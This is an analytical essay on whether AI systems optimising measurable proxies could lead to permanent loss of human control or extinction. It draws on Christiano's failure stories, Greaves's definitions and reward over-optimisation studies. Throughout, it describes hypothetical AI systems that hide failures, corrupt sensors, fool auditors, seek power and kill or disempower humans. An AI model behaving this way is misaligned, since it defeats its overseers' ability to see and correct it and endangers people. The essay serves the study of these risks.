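# Whether optimising proxies could end in human extinction as well as in the permanent loss of humanity's potential

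## Proxies, extinction and lost potential defined

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of something they care about but cannot measure directly. For example, a city that wants safe streets counts reported crimes. The number of reports usually rises and falls with the danger on the streets, so it is useful as long as nobody tries very hard to lower it.

To optimise a proxy is to search for actions that give it a better value. A police chief whose promotion depends on the crime count can lower it by preventing burglaries. She can also lower it by making reports tedious to file or by recording burglaries as lost property, but neither makes anyone safer. How far a proxy diverges from what it stands for depends largely on the optimisation pressure, meaning how hard the search is and how wide a range of options it covers. A chief with a small staff and a year in post may find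 the honest methods and a few tricks, while one with unlimited staff and control over the phone lines would find many more tricks.

Goodhart's law describes this tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once someone makes it a target. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about British monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse when authorities use them for control. The best-known wording is Marilyn Strathern's, which FORRT's glossary entry for researchers, *Goodhart's Law*, traces to her 1997 article on audit in British universities: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In this form the law is a rule of thumb that doesn't specify how fast a measure fails or give any reason to expect the failure to be a disaster. In 2007, for example, the Police Federation of England and Wales complained that performance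 targets had increased arrests for petty offences, which is bad policing but also a problem that people can notice and correct.

Developers train many AI systems on proxies too. They choose a score that a computer can calculate, such as clicks or the ratings of human judges, and adjust the system until it scores well. One argument is that as these systems grow more capable and run more of society, their optimisation of proxies could outpace people's ability to notice and replace bad ones, and humanity could permanently lose its potential. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, set out a version of this argument in a 2019 post. A further argument is that the same process, if it continued, could cause human extinction. Writers on the subject often call both outcomes existential catastrophes.

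### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term "existential risk" its first careful treatment in *Existential Risks* (2002). He defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He distinguished these risks from endurable ones, where humanity can recover or find ways to cope. A Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade would be horrible but would still count as endurable. For an individual, he counted a lifetime prison sentence as terminal, like death, because the prisoner also loses the chance to live as he or she hoped to.

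Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) sorts existential risks into four classes. Humanity might die out before it reaches technological maturity, meaning close to the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that is feasible. It might survive but never reach maturity. It might reach maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", or make a good start and ruin it later. A world run by AI systems that optimise bad proxies would most naturally belong in the third class, because the technology would exist but hardly any of it would serve what people value.

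In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He classifies these catastrophes by whether the lasting result is a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a world whose civilisation is intact but fixed in a terrible form. Under both Bostrom's definitions and Ord's, the claim that AI could cause an existential catastrophe leaves open whether anyone would die.

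### Where the definitions part ways

The most careful comparison is by Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. She begins with the simplest candidate, the extinction of the human species, and finds it wrong in two ways. Humanity will go extinct eventually whatever anyone does, if only through the heat death of the universe, so the worry must be about premature extinction. And the species boundary matters less than it seems to, because successors with human-like intelligence and sentience might carry on whatever was valuable. Her repaired version is the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. That is still too narrow for most purposes, because it leaves out a permanent global tyranny, or a population that a nuclear war has reduced to subsistence for good. So she uses extinction as a benchmark: an existential catastrophe is an event about as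 bad as premature extinction, or worse. (This assumes that premature extinction would be enormously bad, which some moral theories deny. Greaves says that they would need a different benchmark.)

"About as bad" can refer to what actually follows or to what one should expect to follow. On the first reading nobody can be sure, just after an AI-backed dictatorship takes over, that an existential catastrophe has occurred, since the regime might fall next year. The reading also has an odd consequence. If I help someone across the road, and through an unforeseeable chain of births this produces a permanent tyranny a century later, my help was an existential catastrophe. Greaves thinks one could live with that, but she prefers to work with expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probability. In slightly simplified notation, an event $C$ is an existential catastrophe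 when

$$E[V,p]-E[V,p_C] > \alpha\,\big(E[V,p]-E[V,p_X]\big)$$

Here $V$ is the value of the future, $p$ is the set of probabilities that the evidence supports beforehand, $p_C$ is the same set adjusted by supposing that $C$ happens, and $p_X$ is the set adjusted by supposing that humanity goes extinct at once and painlessly. The fraction $\alpha$ is large. Greaves suggests 90% and says 50% would also be reasonable.

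If, for illustration, immediate extinction has a value of 0 and the present outlook has an expected value of 100, an AI takeover that reduces the expected value to 5 removes 95% of it and passes the test at both the 50% and 90% thresholds. A takeover that leaves 30 removes 70%, so it passes at 50% but fails at 90%. A takeover that leaves −20, a future worse than an empty one, removes 120% and is a worse catastrophe than extinction, even though everyone may still be alive.

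The phrase "shifted on the supposition" can be read in more than one way, as Greaves shows with a case she calls Secret lock-in. A dictatorship takes over the world, and powerful AI makes it permanent, but only the inner circle knows this. Years later the public finds out. If we update on the discovery as evidence, the outlook becomes far worse at that moment, and the discovery itself looks like the catastrophe. Greaves prefers to ask what the discovery would *cause*. It would cause nothing so terrible, because the regime was already permanent, so the catastrophe dates from the takeover. (She also considers using objective chances instead of evidence, but finds it unclear which level of description, from chemistry up to social science, should supply them.) With AI systems that run on proxies, people could likewise lose control for good some years before anyone has grounds to say so.

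Greaves then asks whether potential, as Bostrom and Ord use the term, adds anything to expected value. She imagines a dictatorship that will very probably last until humanity dies out, though humanity has about a 1% chance of overthrowing it. If potential means the value of the best future still possible, this dictatorship has destroyed none of it, which cannot be right. If potential instead means how well things would go if humanity followed the best available policy, the definition excludes the tyrannies people worry about, which are worrying precisely because nobody expects humanity to follow that policy. Greaves concludes that potential, sensibly understood, amounts to expected value. I find the dictatorship example convincing, and it implies that a world can have lost its potential even if it has a slim hope of regaining control.

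Finally, Greaves's preferred definition requires a *permanent* loss of a large fraction of expected value. A sadist who created an astronomical number of tortured people this century, and then died leaving no trace, could destroy as much expected value as extinction would, but Greaves regards such a brief episode as unlike the cases of real concern.

### Extinction, curtailment, loss of control and lock-in

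Extinction, in the plain sense, means that all humans have died and left no living human descendants. This condition is demanding because a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the wide range of environments people inhabit and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce, as ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) notes in *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes.

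Bostrom's sense of "extinction" differs from the plain one because by "humanity" he means Earth-originating intelligent life, which arguably includes AI systems that humans built. If such systems killed everyone and went on to build a civilisation, humans would be extinct, but "humanity" in his sense might not be. His examples of a flawed future include an outcome like this, in which machines without conscious experience have replaced biological minds, so that there is great wealth and arguably nobody to enjoy it. Readers of this literature therefore have to check whether "extinction" refers to humans or to all Earth-originating intelligent life.

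Curtailment is the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential while humans survive. Whether it has happened depends on what a good future would have contained, and two people who agree on every fact about a world could disagree about that. Extinction, by contrast, is a factual matter, at least once we have settled who counts as a descendant.

Loss of control occurs when humans can no longer change what the AI systems running society pursue, and it is permanent if they never regain that ability. In principle it could occur without curtailment, if the systems happened to pursue something very good. A nuclear war that ended advanced civilisation with no AI involved would be curtailment without loss of control.

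Lock-in is a state of the world that people can no longer change, even if they want to. Permanent loss of control is one kind, and a human dictatorship that nobody can remove is another. The term is neutral, since a good constitution could also be locked in. Ord uses it more broadly and describes extinction, too, as a set of futures in which we are locked.

### Four test cases

Four cases are somewhat hard to classify with these terms. In one, AI systems keep a few thousand humans alive in a reserve and use the rest of the planet for something else. In another, they store human genomes and brain scans but keep no humans alive. In a third, digital minds descended from humans, perhaps copies of particular people's brains, take over from biological humans. In the last, humans lose control of the AI systems for twenty years and then regain it.

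| Case | Extinction? | Most potential lost? | Permanent loss of control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small reserve | No | Yes, unless reversed | Yes, unless reversed |
| Stored data | Yes | Yes, unless revival is likely | Yes, unless revival restores it |
| Digital descendants | Depends on who counts as a descendant | Depends on what their lives are like | Depends on who steers afterwards |
| Control lost, then regained | No | No, barring lasting damage | No |

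The reserve is the purest case of curtailment. Bostrom describes a similar case, in which a small population scrapes by in a wrecked ecosystem while great technological powers go unused, and he counts it as an existential catastrophe "if not reversed". Comfort would not obviously change that judgement, because a few thousand contented people are still a tiny part of what the future could have held. Someone who thinks that the AI systems outside the fence have valuable lives of their own might still rate the world as a whole more highly. The classification also depends on when the outcome is assessed, since curtailment would become extinction if the reserve's keepers closed it after three centuries.

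In the archive case, humans are extinct, because everyone is dead and a file that nobody runs is not a living descendant. Whether this is also an existential catastrophe depends on how probable revival is. The mere possibility of revival is not enough to rule out catastrophe, since Greaves points out that even after ordinary extinction a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity down to the last atom. If the AI systems keep the scans as a curiosity and have no plans for them, the extinction is an existential catastrophe. If they are very likely to restore a large and free population next century, humans are extinct in the meantime, but most of the expected value may survive.

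There is some agreement in the literature that the replacement of *Homo sapiens* by descendants, including digital ones, need not be a catastrophe. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), contains a thought experiment in which humans evolve over millions of years into a wiser and more altruistic species. *Homo sapiens* would be gone, but it is hard to see why that would be a disaster. Bostrom goes further and suggests that permanently ruling out such a transformation could itself be an existential catastrophe. Ord, in a passage reproduced in *Are existential risks just about humanity*, says that his focus on humanity is not meant to exclude successors to *Homo sapiens*. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, a post that compares the terms, does not count it as "extinction" if humanity is replaced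 by descendants we would be happy to be replaced by, such as brain emulations.

The agreement has limits. Ord's examples of dystopias that people might choose include a world where humans deliberately hand over to machines that turn out to be incapable of feeling. Greaves notes, however, that AI without sentience could replace humanity and still create many other beings who live well, in which case extinction need not be an existential catastrophe. Whether humanity's replacements count as its descendants is therefore a separate question from whether the future they create is valuable. Copies of human minds have some claim to be descendants, but a system trained to maximise a score has much less, however well it does afterwards.

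A temporary loss of control seems not to be an existential catastrophe, since it resembles Bostrom's ten-year Reich, which is perhaps terrible but endurable. However, humans might regain control of a planet that had been ruined beyond repair in the meantime, which would be curtailment even with humans back in charge. On an expected-value definition, the verdict also depends on the chance of recovery when control was lost. If that chance was 1%, an existential catastrophe did occur, and the recovery was a second event of about the same size in the other direction, which Greaves, borrowing a word from Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt, calls an existential eucatastrophe. When the question is what finally became of humanity, it seems better to say simply that control was lost and then regained.

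### The question in two parts

Does the optimisation of proxies lead to a permanent loss of human control? And does that loss lead on to extinction? Writing $L$ for the permanent loss of control and $E$ for extinction as a result of it, the probability of extinction by this route is

$$P(L \text{ and } E) = P(L)\times P(E \mid L)$$

Two people could both put $P(L)$ at 20% and still disagree widely about the probability of extinction. If one thinks that AI systems in control would kill or outlast everybody nine times in ten, her probability of extinction is 18%. If the other thinks this would happen one time in ten, his is 2%, and most of what he fears resembles the reserve.

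The route leaves out other ways AI might contribute to a catastrophe. ÓhÉigeartaigh lists humans using AI in war, and AI advancing dangerous sciences such as bioengineering faster than anyone can govern them. Either could kill a great many people while humans were still directing the AI.

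## Christiano's account and whether it includes extinction

Paul Christiano published *What failure looks like* on the LessWrong forum on 17 March 2019. He described what he considered a more realistic picture of AI catastrophe than the stereotype of one powerful, malicious system taking its creators by surprise. Part I describes AI systems that pursue measurable proxies, and Part II describes systems that seek influence for themselves. Christiano assumes throughout that people have failed to solve intent alignment, meaning that they cannot build AI systems that try to do what their operators want. He also assumes that AI improves slowly enough for people to deploy it widely before things go badly wrong. He thought that very fast progress would lead to much the same problems inside one laboratory.

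The post is an informal story without a model or experiments, so how convincing it is depends on whether each step would lead to the next. Readers have disagreed about the ending of Part I. Some took it to leave humans alive but powerless, while others thought Christiano had stopped the story just before the worst part.

### The steps of Part I

Suppose I want to persuade Bob to vote for Alice. I can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or build a good model of Bob and search for whatever will persuade him. Either way, I soon find out whether I have succeeded. Now suppose I want to help Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice, which depends on whether her victory would help create the kind of society he wants. Trial and error is not much use here, because I can't quickly find out whether I have helped. I need to understand what I am doing and why it should work.

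This is one of several pairs Christiano uses to contrast goals that are easy to measure over a short time with goals that are not. Raising someone's reported life satisfaction is easier to measure than helping them live a good life, and increasing their wealth on paper is easier to measure than increasing their real control over resources. His list also includes the police chief's crime count.

In Christiano's account, machine learning lets people try a huge number of strategies and search enormous spaces of possible actions, which helps far more with goals that are easy to measure than with others. Companies and governments already favour what they can measure, and machine learning would strengthen that habit.

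Tobias Baumann objected under Christiano's post that human organisations have always had this problem, and that a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue hard-to-measure goals too. Christiano agreed that AI need not have an advantage at easy goals. He was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong, given that much of machine learning amounts to trying things and doing more of what works. He added that getting past this limitation would, in some real sense, require solving alignment. Another commenter, Jan Kulveit, suggested that human values might themselves be complicated combinations of easily measured goals and models of the world, in which case a rich enough proxy could capture them. The step therefore depends on how developers continue to train their systems and on how complicated human values are.

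Next, people deploy these systems across society, at first with good reason, because businesses become more profitable and many people become richer. Christiano says that people's thinking and talking about the future they want now has a powerful influence on where society goes. He expects this influence to weaken relative to that of automated reasoning improved through trial and error, until easily measured goals determine society's direction.

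The proxies then stop tracking what they stood for. An automated police force at first reduces complaints by doing its job well, but eventually does so by hiding its failures, suppressing complaints and intimidating citizens. Corporations pursue profit through manipulation, extortion and theft. Investors still own shares in these corporations, and some try to use the money to change the world, but their advisers merely convince them that they have had an effect. Legislation becomes a way of seeming to address problems, which the systems achieve by making the problems harder for people to perceive. The last two failures are especially dangerous because they make people less able to notice the others.

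In Christiano's account, people at first notice what is happening and improve the proxies or forbid the worst abuses, but his argument depends heavily on these corrections ceasing to work. As society becomes more complicated, he says, correcting proxies becomes too hard for human reasoning, so people have to hand the job to systems that also learn by trial and error. Those systems need a score of their own. If developers train an automated inspector to reduce the number of police scandals that become public, for example, the inspector can succeed by hiding scandals. Eventually, any large attempt at reform meets resistance from "the collective optimization of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals".

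Donald Hobson, another commenter, doubted that things would get this far. An AI optimising for fewer reported crimes might begin by making the report forms longer, and people would quickly realise what it was doing. They would catch and patch it many times before it found a trick nobody could see, and those failures would teach them a good deal about what to look for. He expected the result to be no worse aligned than modern capitalism. But he was assuming systems only a little better than those of 2019, which can learn that people object to something only by doing it, at least in simulation. He said a superintelligence would make the argument irrelevant.

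Christiano has more capable systems in mind. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he says that AI systems could know their domains better than any human, think very quickly and exist in great numbers. Today, people who deploy an AI system often have to understand its domain quite well, but they are likely to automate deployment too. If they do, the humans who should catch the long-form trick may no longer know how crime reports work.

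Rohin Shah was optimistic for a different reason. He somewhat expected people to solve the Part I problem by default, because they could also use powerful AI to improve human reasoning, whereas the story seems to keep human reasoning about as strong as it is now. This objection is serious, and the story holds only if the help people get from AI arrives too late or suffers from the same problem, as when an adviser learns to give explanations that satisfy people instead of true ones.

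Christiano expects that any popular movements for reform in this world would be badly directed. A state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Educated opinion is divided, because people do get richer for a while and the AI systems' purposes are not obviously worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. There may never be a moment when most people agree that things have gone wrong.

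Christiano calls the outcome in Part I "going out with a whimper". Human control over the levers of power weakens until people have no real ability to influence where society is going. In his final sentence, he writes that by the time "we spread through the stars", our current values are only one force among many, and not a very strong one.

In Part II, Christiano worries instead that training could produce systems that seek influence for its own sake. Training tries out many ways of behaving and keeps those that score well, and such systems would score well because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. Tests for good behaviour could make the problem worse by rewarding the systems that are best at appearing to behave well. These systems would be useful and well behaved until society could no longer recover if many of them failed at once. They might then stop cooperating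 during a war or a cyberattack, which Christiano calls "going out with a bang". He also describes a bloodless version, in which automated forces ignore an order from military leaders. The world of Part I could turn into this one quite suddenly, and he sees no clear distinction between a system whose proxy has broken down completely and one that was never pursuing the proxy.

### Readings in which humans survive

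In the last sentence of Part I, "we" are still alive and apparently travelling between stars, so it is not surprising that early readers did not find extinction there. Dylan Matthews, who wrote about the post for Vox, said that the first scenario "doesn't precisely envision human extinction" and instead envisions "human irrelevance". The *Alignment Newsletter*, which summarised safety research for people in the field, said that the Vox article explained Part I well.

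Clarke (2020) states this reading most fully in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*. He had spent about 70 hours on Christiano's post and found Part I more nebulous than Part II. He observed that AI systems do not directly cause human extinction in Part I, so the story describes an existential catastrophe only if the world gets stuck in a bad state. He thought Christiano had not made clear why that would happen. Clarke then proposed five mechanisms of lock-in, including competition between companies and resistance by the AI systems themselves.

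Clarke also found it unclear how bad the locked-in world would be. This matters because, in his summary, humanity permanently loses "some" of its ability to steer, while on Greaves's definition an existential catastrophe requires the loss of a large fraction of expected value. A world in which human values are one weak force among many might contain a great deal that people would consider good, or almost nothing. Eli Tyre pointed out in the comments that a lot also depends on whether the AI systems are suffering or enjoying their existence. Asked on the podcast AXRP (2021) about a future in which people fail at alignment as badly as possible, Christiano put the loss at close to, but not quite, 100%.

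Hobson disputed Clarke's premise in a comment on Clarke's post, arguing that AI systems which optimised simple goals hard enough would eventually wipe out humanity as a side effect. He later added that he was describing the end state, and that humans might first survive for a period, possibly decades, in which things went wrong in the way Christiano described. On this view, Part I accurately describes an early stage.

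### Shulman's objection and Christiano's replies

Carl Shulman had made a related complaint in 2019, in the comments on the original post. He thought Christiano's phrasing "systematically misleads readers" into believing that no robot armies seize control of the world in these scenarios. By the time AI systems come into conflict with humanity, Shulman said, every army that matters will be robotic. Systems with bad proxies or a tendency to seek influence would therefore control military force that humans could not overcome even if united. They could take everything humans own and use it for their own ends. They might also kill the existing humans, perhaps after scanning their brains for information. He cited the Vox article as evidence that readers were missing this.

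If AI systems control all the force, as in Shulman's objection, humans survive only as long as those systems let them. That is compatible with both the small reserve from the previous section and extinction. Vanessa Kosoy doubted that armies were necessary. She could imagine AI systems taking over mostly by persuasion and manipulation, then physically eliminating humans as an afterthought once they had machines to replace human manual labour.

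Christiano replied several times in 2019, and his replies differed between the two parts. He largely agreed about Part II. He said that robot armies were an important part of it, that he had meant "influence" to include control of the military, and that the phrase "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. His main reservation was that humans would probably lose before any AI army could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to fail than losing a straightforward war. He thought emphasising the army could make unity look like a solution when it would only give humans more time.

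He did not think robot armies were a short-term concern in Part I, where the only problem is that people have specified the wrong goals. He thought people could probably build systems that really avoid killing anyone. One simple method would be to train a system to take actions that it predicts will lead to videos people rate as acceptable. People would rate a video of robots killing their neighbours terribly, so the system would avoid actions that lead to such killings. The deeper failures would involve facts too complicated for a human viewer to understand, and the videos would still look fine.

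He concluded from this that working out how to write an objective that will not make an AI kill everyone is neither the important nor the interesting part of specifying an objective, although he said much discussion of AI safety is about that. In his view, people should worry about their AI killing everyone only because of what researchers call inner alignment, the problem that training may produce a system with different goals from those its developers were training for. In 2019, then, Christiano attributed the danger of mass killing mainly to the kind of failure in Part II.

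Shulman answered by citing Christiano's earlier argument that an AI which pursues good-looking observations may be able to corrupt the cameras more easily than it can improve the world. If so, a system that people trained on acceptable videos could seize the cameras and then do anything outside their view. Shulman asked whether Christiano was now very confident that no AI company would build such a system.

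Christiano said that his earlier description was of the problem to be solved, and that he thought people would most likely solve it. His median outcome was that people align AI well enough to avoid catastrophe. If they failed, his median outcome was that they would still solve enough of the problem to avoid the most overt failures, such as AI tampering with sensors and killing people, for at least what those involved would experience as a long time. Most ways of corrupting a camera pass through stages where a weaker AI could spot signs of tampering and give the system a low score. He thought this protection would eventually break down, but quite late.

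Christiano identified what may be the real source of the disagreement. People who expect things to go well tend to think the most realistic failures are near misses, in which humanity avoids the obvious disasters but falls to a subtle one. Those who expect things to go badly think the most realistic failure is complete, with humanity never close to solving the problem. Christiano wrote Part I as a near miss, but Shulman doubted that such in-between worlds would be stable.

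They disagreed less about what happens afterwards than the post suggests. Christiano agreed that a robot takeover would follow shortly, mostly because of the singularity, the period when AI makes technological change extraordinarily fast. He guessed that the delay might be on the order of a year, depending on how early things had gone wrong. He conceded that "in that sense Part I is misleading", and said that its last sentence, about spreading through the stars, was the most misleading. The whole period that Part I describes could seem brief to an onlooker. He doubted that anyone would much care what had happened in 2048 and 2049 if there were a Dyson sphere (a vast structure that captures the Sun's energy) in 2050.

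He still defended his choice of what to describe, because Part I covers the last period when people could do anything to avoid doom. By the time robot armies are killing everyone, it is far too late. He also thought the image of killer robots leads people to underestimate how hard alignment is, because they assume that an AI which kills nobody must be safe. And he wanted a story that would be reasonably accurate whatever one believed about the singularity. These are good reasons to end the story there, but they also mean that a reader cannot infer humanity's final fate from where it ends.

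About two years after the post, Christiano said in another discussion that the whimper might ultimately turn into something abrupt, unless people were too disorganised even to fight back. He thought such disorganisation fairly likely if there was a catastrophe at all. He said that people might simply fail when they finally tried to replace the AI systems they had deployed, or that everything might look fine to them because they had permanently lost the ability to perceive or act in the real world, especially beyond Earth. He now called it an error to have left out what happens after the singularity, though he still thought all the important decisions would be over by then.

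### The 2021 story

In 2021 Christiano also wrote a longer and more concrete failure story, which is the best evidence of where he thought optimising proxies could lead on its own. He assumed that AI systems keep doing what their training encouraged, producing results that humans will judge to be good in hindsight, and that none of them has a secret goal from the start. He thought this somewhat improbable, but assumed it to isolate the danger of bad objectives.

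Early on, these systems cheat in ways that people can discover. An automated adviser puts someone's savings into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report excellent results with no corresponding revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city but corrupt the communications so that all appears well. People respond sensibly by penalising an adviser when a fraud comes to light, auditing the auditors, and installing so many cameras that tampering with one will show up on others. The systems learn to make things look good next year as well as today.

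This works for a long time. People are healthier and wealthier, and nobody seems to be dying in the automated economy. But that economy becomes impossible to understand. A human who takes a factory apart finds machines whose purpose she cannot work out, and the only way to learn whether the factory makes weapons is to ask another AI. By now, AI systems whose goal is that nobody ever reports a problem have built the network of sensors and auditors. Countries hesitate to shut it all down because doing so would make them militarily irrelevant.

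Eventually the machinery for detecting problems breaks down completely, and no report shows it. AI systems destroy sensors, seize data centres and replace training data with "images of optimal news forever". They stop or kill the humans who try to intervene. Everything is then perfect by the machines' standards, but humans are, as Christiano puts it, "either dead or totally disempowered".

Here the systems kill people to protect a proxy, which goes beyond Part I. The 2021 story can be read as an account of the late breakdown Christiano predicted in 2019, when he said that the safeguards against tampering and killing would eventually fail. That reading reconciles the story with his remark, also from 2019, that only inner alignment gives reason to fear an AI killing everyone. He did not present the story as his central forecast. In it, alignment is harder, society is more competent and the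 outcome is worse than he expected, and he guessed that the story lay around the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. If the systems had goals of their own, he expected them to disempower humans earlier.

So Part I, as Christiano wrote it, ends with humans alive but no longer in control. He did not expect this to last long before an open takeover. By 2021 he was willing to tell a story in which proxy-driven systems kill people, though he left open whether they kill everyone. In the notation of the previous section, his account concerns $P(L)$, the probability that humans permanently lose control, and he does not estimate $P(E \mid L)$, the probability that extinction follows.

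### How Hilton gets from proxies to extinction

A well-known popular version of Christiano's account does include extinction. Benjamin Hilton wrote *What could an AI-caused existential catastrophe actually look like?* in 2022 for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. One of its two stories is about "getting what you measure", and Hilton credits it to Christiano. He says that in this scenario the pursuit of proxy goals leads to "total disempowerment or even extinction".

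The early steps match Part I. Automated police suppress complaints, countries that refuse to automate fall behind, and people gradually lose the ability to correct the systems, partly because the systems learn to prevent it. Hilton says that if people are good at adjusting the systems, but not good enough, humans may survive and lose all influence over their future. In other cases, he says, "we'd eventually go extinct". The AI systems have an incentive to seek power, and therefore to build and use destructive capabilities. Once they have a fairly large chance of success, they might attack with cyberwarfare or autonomous weapons, or pay or coerce people to help.

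This explanation does not establish that humans would go extinct. Hilton describes an attack meant to "disempower humans" and calls the result an existential catastrophe, which it could be even if most people survived. He gives a reason for extinction earlier in the article, in a list of ways an AI might gain power, where he notes that human extinction would completely remove any threat humans could pose to it. The argument for extinction therefore needs two claims beyond the failure of proxies: that systems with bad proxies will seek power, and that they will do better by killing everyone than by leaving people alive and harmless.

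Hilton's version of power-seeking also differs from the one in Part II, because he supposes that systems seek power as a means to their goals. When a commenter raised this idea in 2019, Christiano replied that he was more concerned about training that happens to select systems that seek influence. Christiano later came to regard power-seeking as the main way that the failures of Part I become permanent. Hilton's case for extinction depends on adding power-seeking to the proxy story, whereas the 2019 post had largely kept it for Part II.

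## What strong optimisation does to whatever a proxy leaves out

Christiano's account depends on proxies failing more badly as AI systems search harder, and he supports this claim with examples, such as the police force that hides its failures. Other researchers have studied the claim with mathematics and with experiments on language models, and have found conditions under which a hard enough search makes the outcome arbitrarily bad. Their work doesn't model human survival, so anyone who argues that optimisation could cause extinction has to add assumptions about what humans need and what the proxy measures.

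### A theorem about incomplete objectives

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) opens with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and starved when his food did too. The paper's model generalises his mistake of leaving food out of the wish. A person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, such as wealth, health and clean air. A robot, which stands for any AI agent, receives a proxy that includes only $J$ of them, where $J<L$.

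The attributes compete for shared resources. A state of the world, $s$, lists the levels of all $L$ attributes and is possible only when $C(s)\le 0$, where $C$ is a continuous function that rises whenever any attribute rises. The person's utility, $U(s)$, is also continuous and rises with every attribute. Attribute $i$ cannot fall below a minimum, $b_i$. The robot changes the world gradually, passing only through possible states, until the proxy is as high as it can get.

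Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. Suppose the proxy leaves out clean air, and the robot stopped while the air was still cleaner than the minimum. The robot could have let the air get a little dirtier, used the freed resources to make more of something the proxy counts, and scored higher, so it would not have stopped there. This requires only that the robot have another use for the resources that keep the air clean, not that it dislike clean air.

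A minimum might be perfectly tolerable, so this alone does not establish that the person ends up worse off. Their second theorem deals with that. Take any level of utility $u$, however low. Optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings utility down to $u$ or below if two conditions hold:

- for every level of utility, the set of possible states that reach it, $\{s : C(s)\le 0 \text{ and } U(s)\ge u\}$, is compact, meaning closed and bounded;
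- at least one omitted attribute has a low enough minimum.

Compactness here means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Given some technical assumptions, compactness is guaranteed if each attribute has diminishing returns, bringing less and less benefit for the resources it uses as it grows. The condition is also necessary, because without it there is some incomplete proxy that a robot could pursue forever while utility kept returning to a decent level.

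Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. If, for illustration, those two start at 1 and the other two at 7, utility starts at 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20, when all four values are 5, and then falls to about 14, when diversity and well-being reach zero. Designers who checked only while utility was rising would conclude that the proxy worked well.

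The loss in this version is small because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. Utility can become arbitrarily low only if some omitted attribute can fall to a ruinous level. If that attribute is farmland, reducing it to its minimum could kill everyone, whereas nobody would die from a lack of variety in their videos. The theorem is about utility, so whether the loss includes extinction depends on what the designers left out.

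The model also assumes that more of anything people value leaves less room for everything else. That isn't true of an economy that runs on human labour, where healthier people produce more and so leave more room for other things. The theorem fits best where humans use resources and contribute nothing to the score.

The model has two solutions. If the robot holds every omitted attribute constant, gains on the proxy are real gains, but this requires protecting a large and largely unknown set of things. Alternatively, the person can keep updating the proxy. If the robot wastes nothing, a proxy made of the attributes that currently matter most to her will improve her situation for a while, and she can switch to a new proxy before the improvement ends. The recommender's designers, for instance, could add diversity to the proxy once it became scarce. This error correction works only while she can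 see what is happening and the robot still accepts a new goal or an order to stop, so a permanent loss of control would rule it out.

### Measured over-optimisation

Developers often train language models against a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. The reward model is a proxy, and a language model can optimise it too hard. Checking true quality throughout training would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's choices, optimised language models against these proxies, and tracked the gold score.

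They used two methods. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning (RL), training changes the language model itself so that its answers score better. Gao and colleagues measured optimisation pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a number that grows as the model's probabilities for different answers move away from those of the original model. With $d$ as the square root of this divergence, the gold score $R$ followed two formulas:

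$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the methods and depend on the reward model. Both curves start at zero, rise and then fall. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. In reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Beyond these zero points, the formulas imply that the model is worse than the one the developers started with, even though its proxy score is still rising.

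Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-$n$ formula on samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more data gave better gold scores. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimise more than one with 1.2 billion. This is mildly reassuring, though both models are tiny by current standards.

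*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), concludes that over-optimisation persists in both kinds of training and when a system only selects among finished answers.

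Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ the permitted KL divergence and $p$ the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a typical prompt, the average improvement over the original model is at most

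$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Once $K$ exceeds roughly the logarithm of the amount of data, further optimisation cannot raise this ceiling and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. More data raises the ceiling very slowly. Doubling it would take roughly the fourth power of the number of comparisons, so developers with a thousand comparisons would need a trillion. Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The law accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

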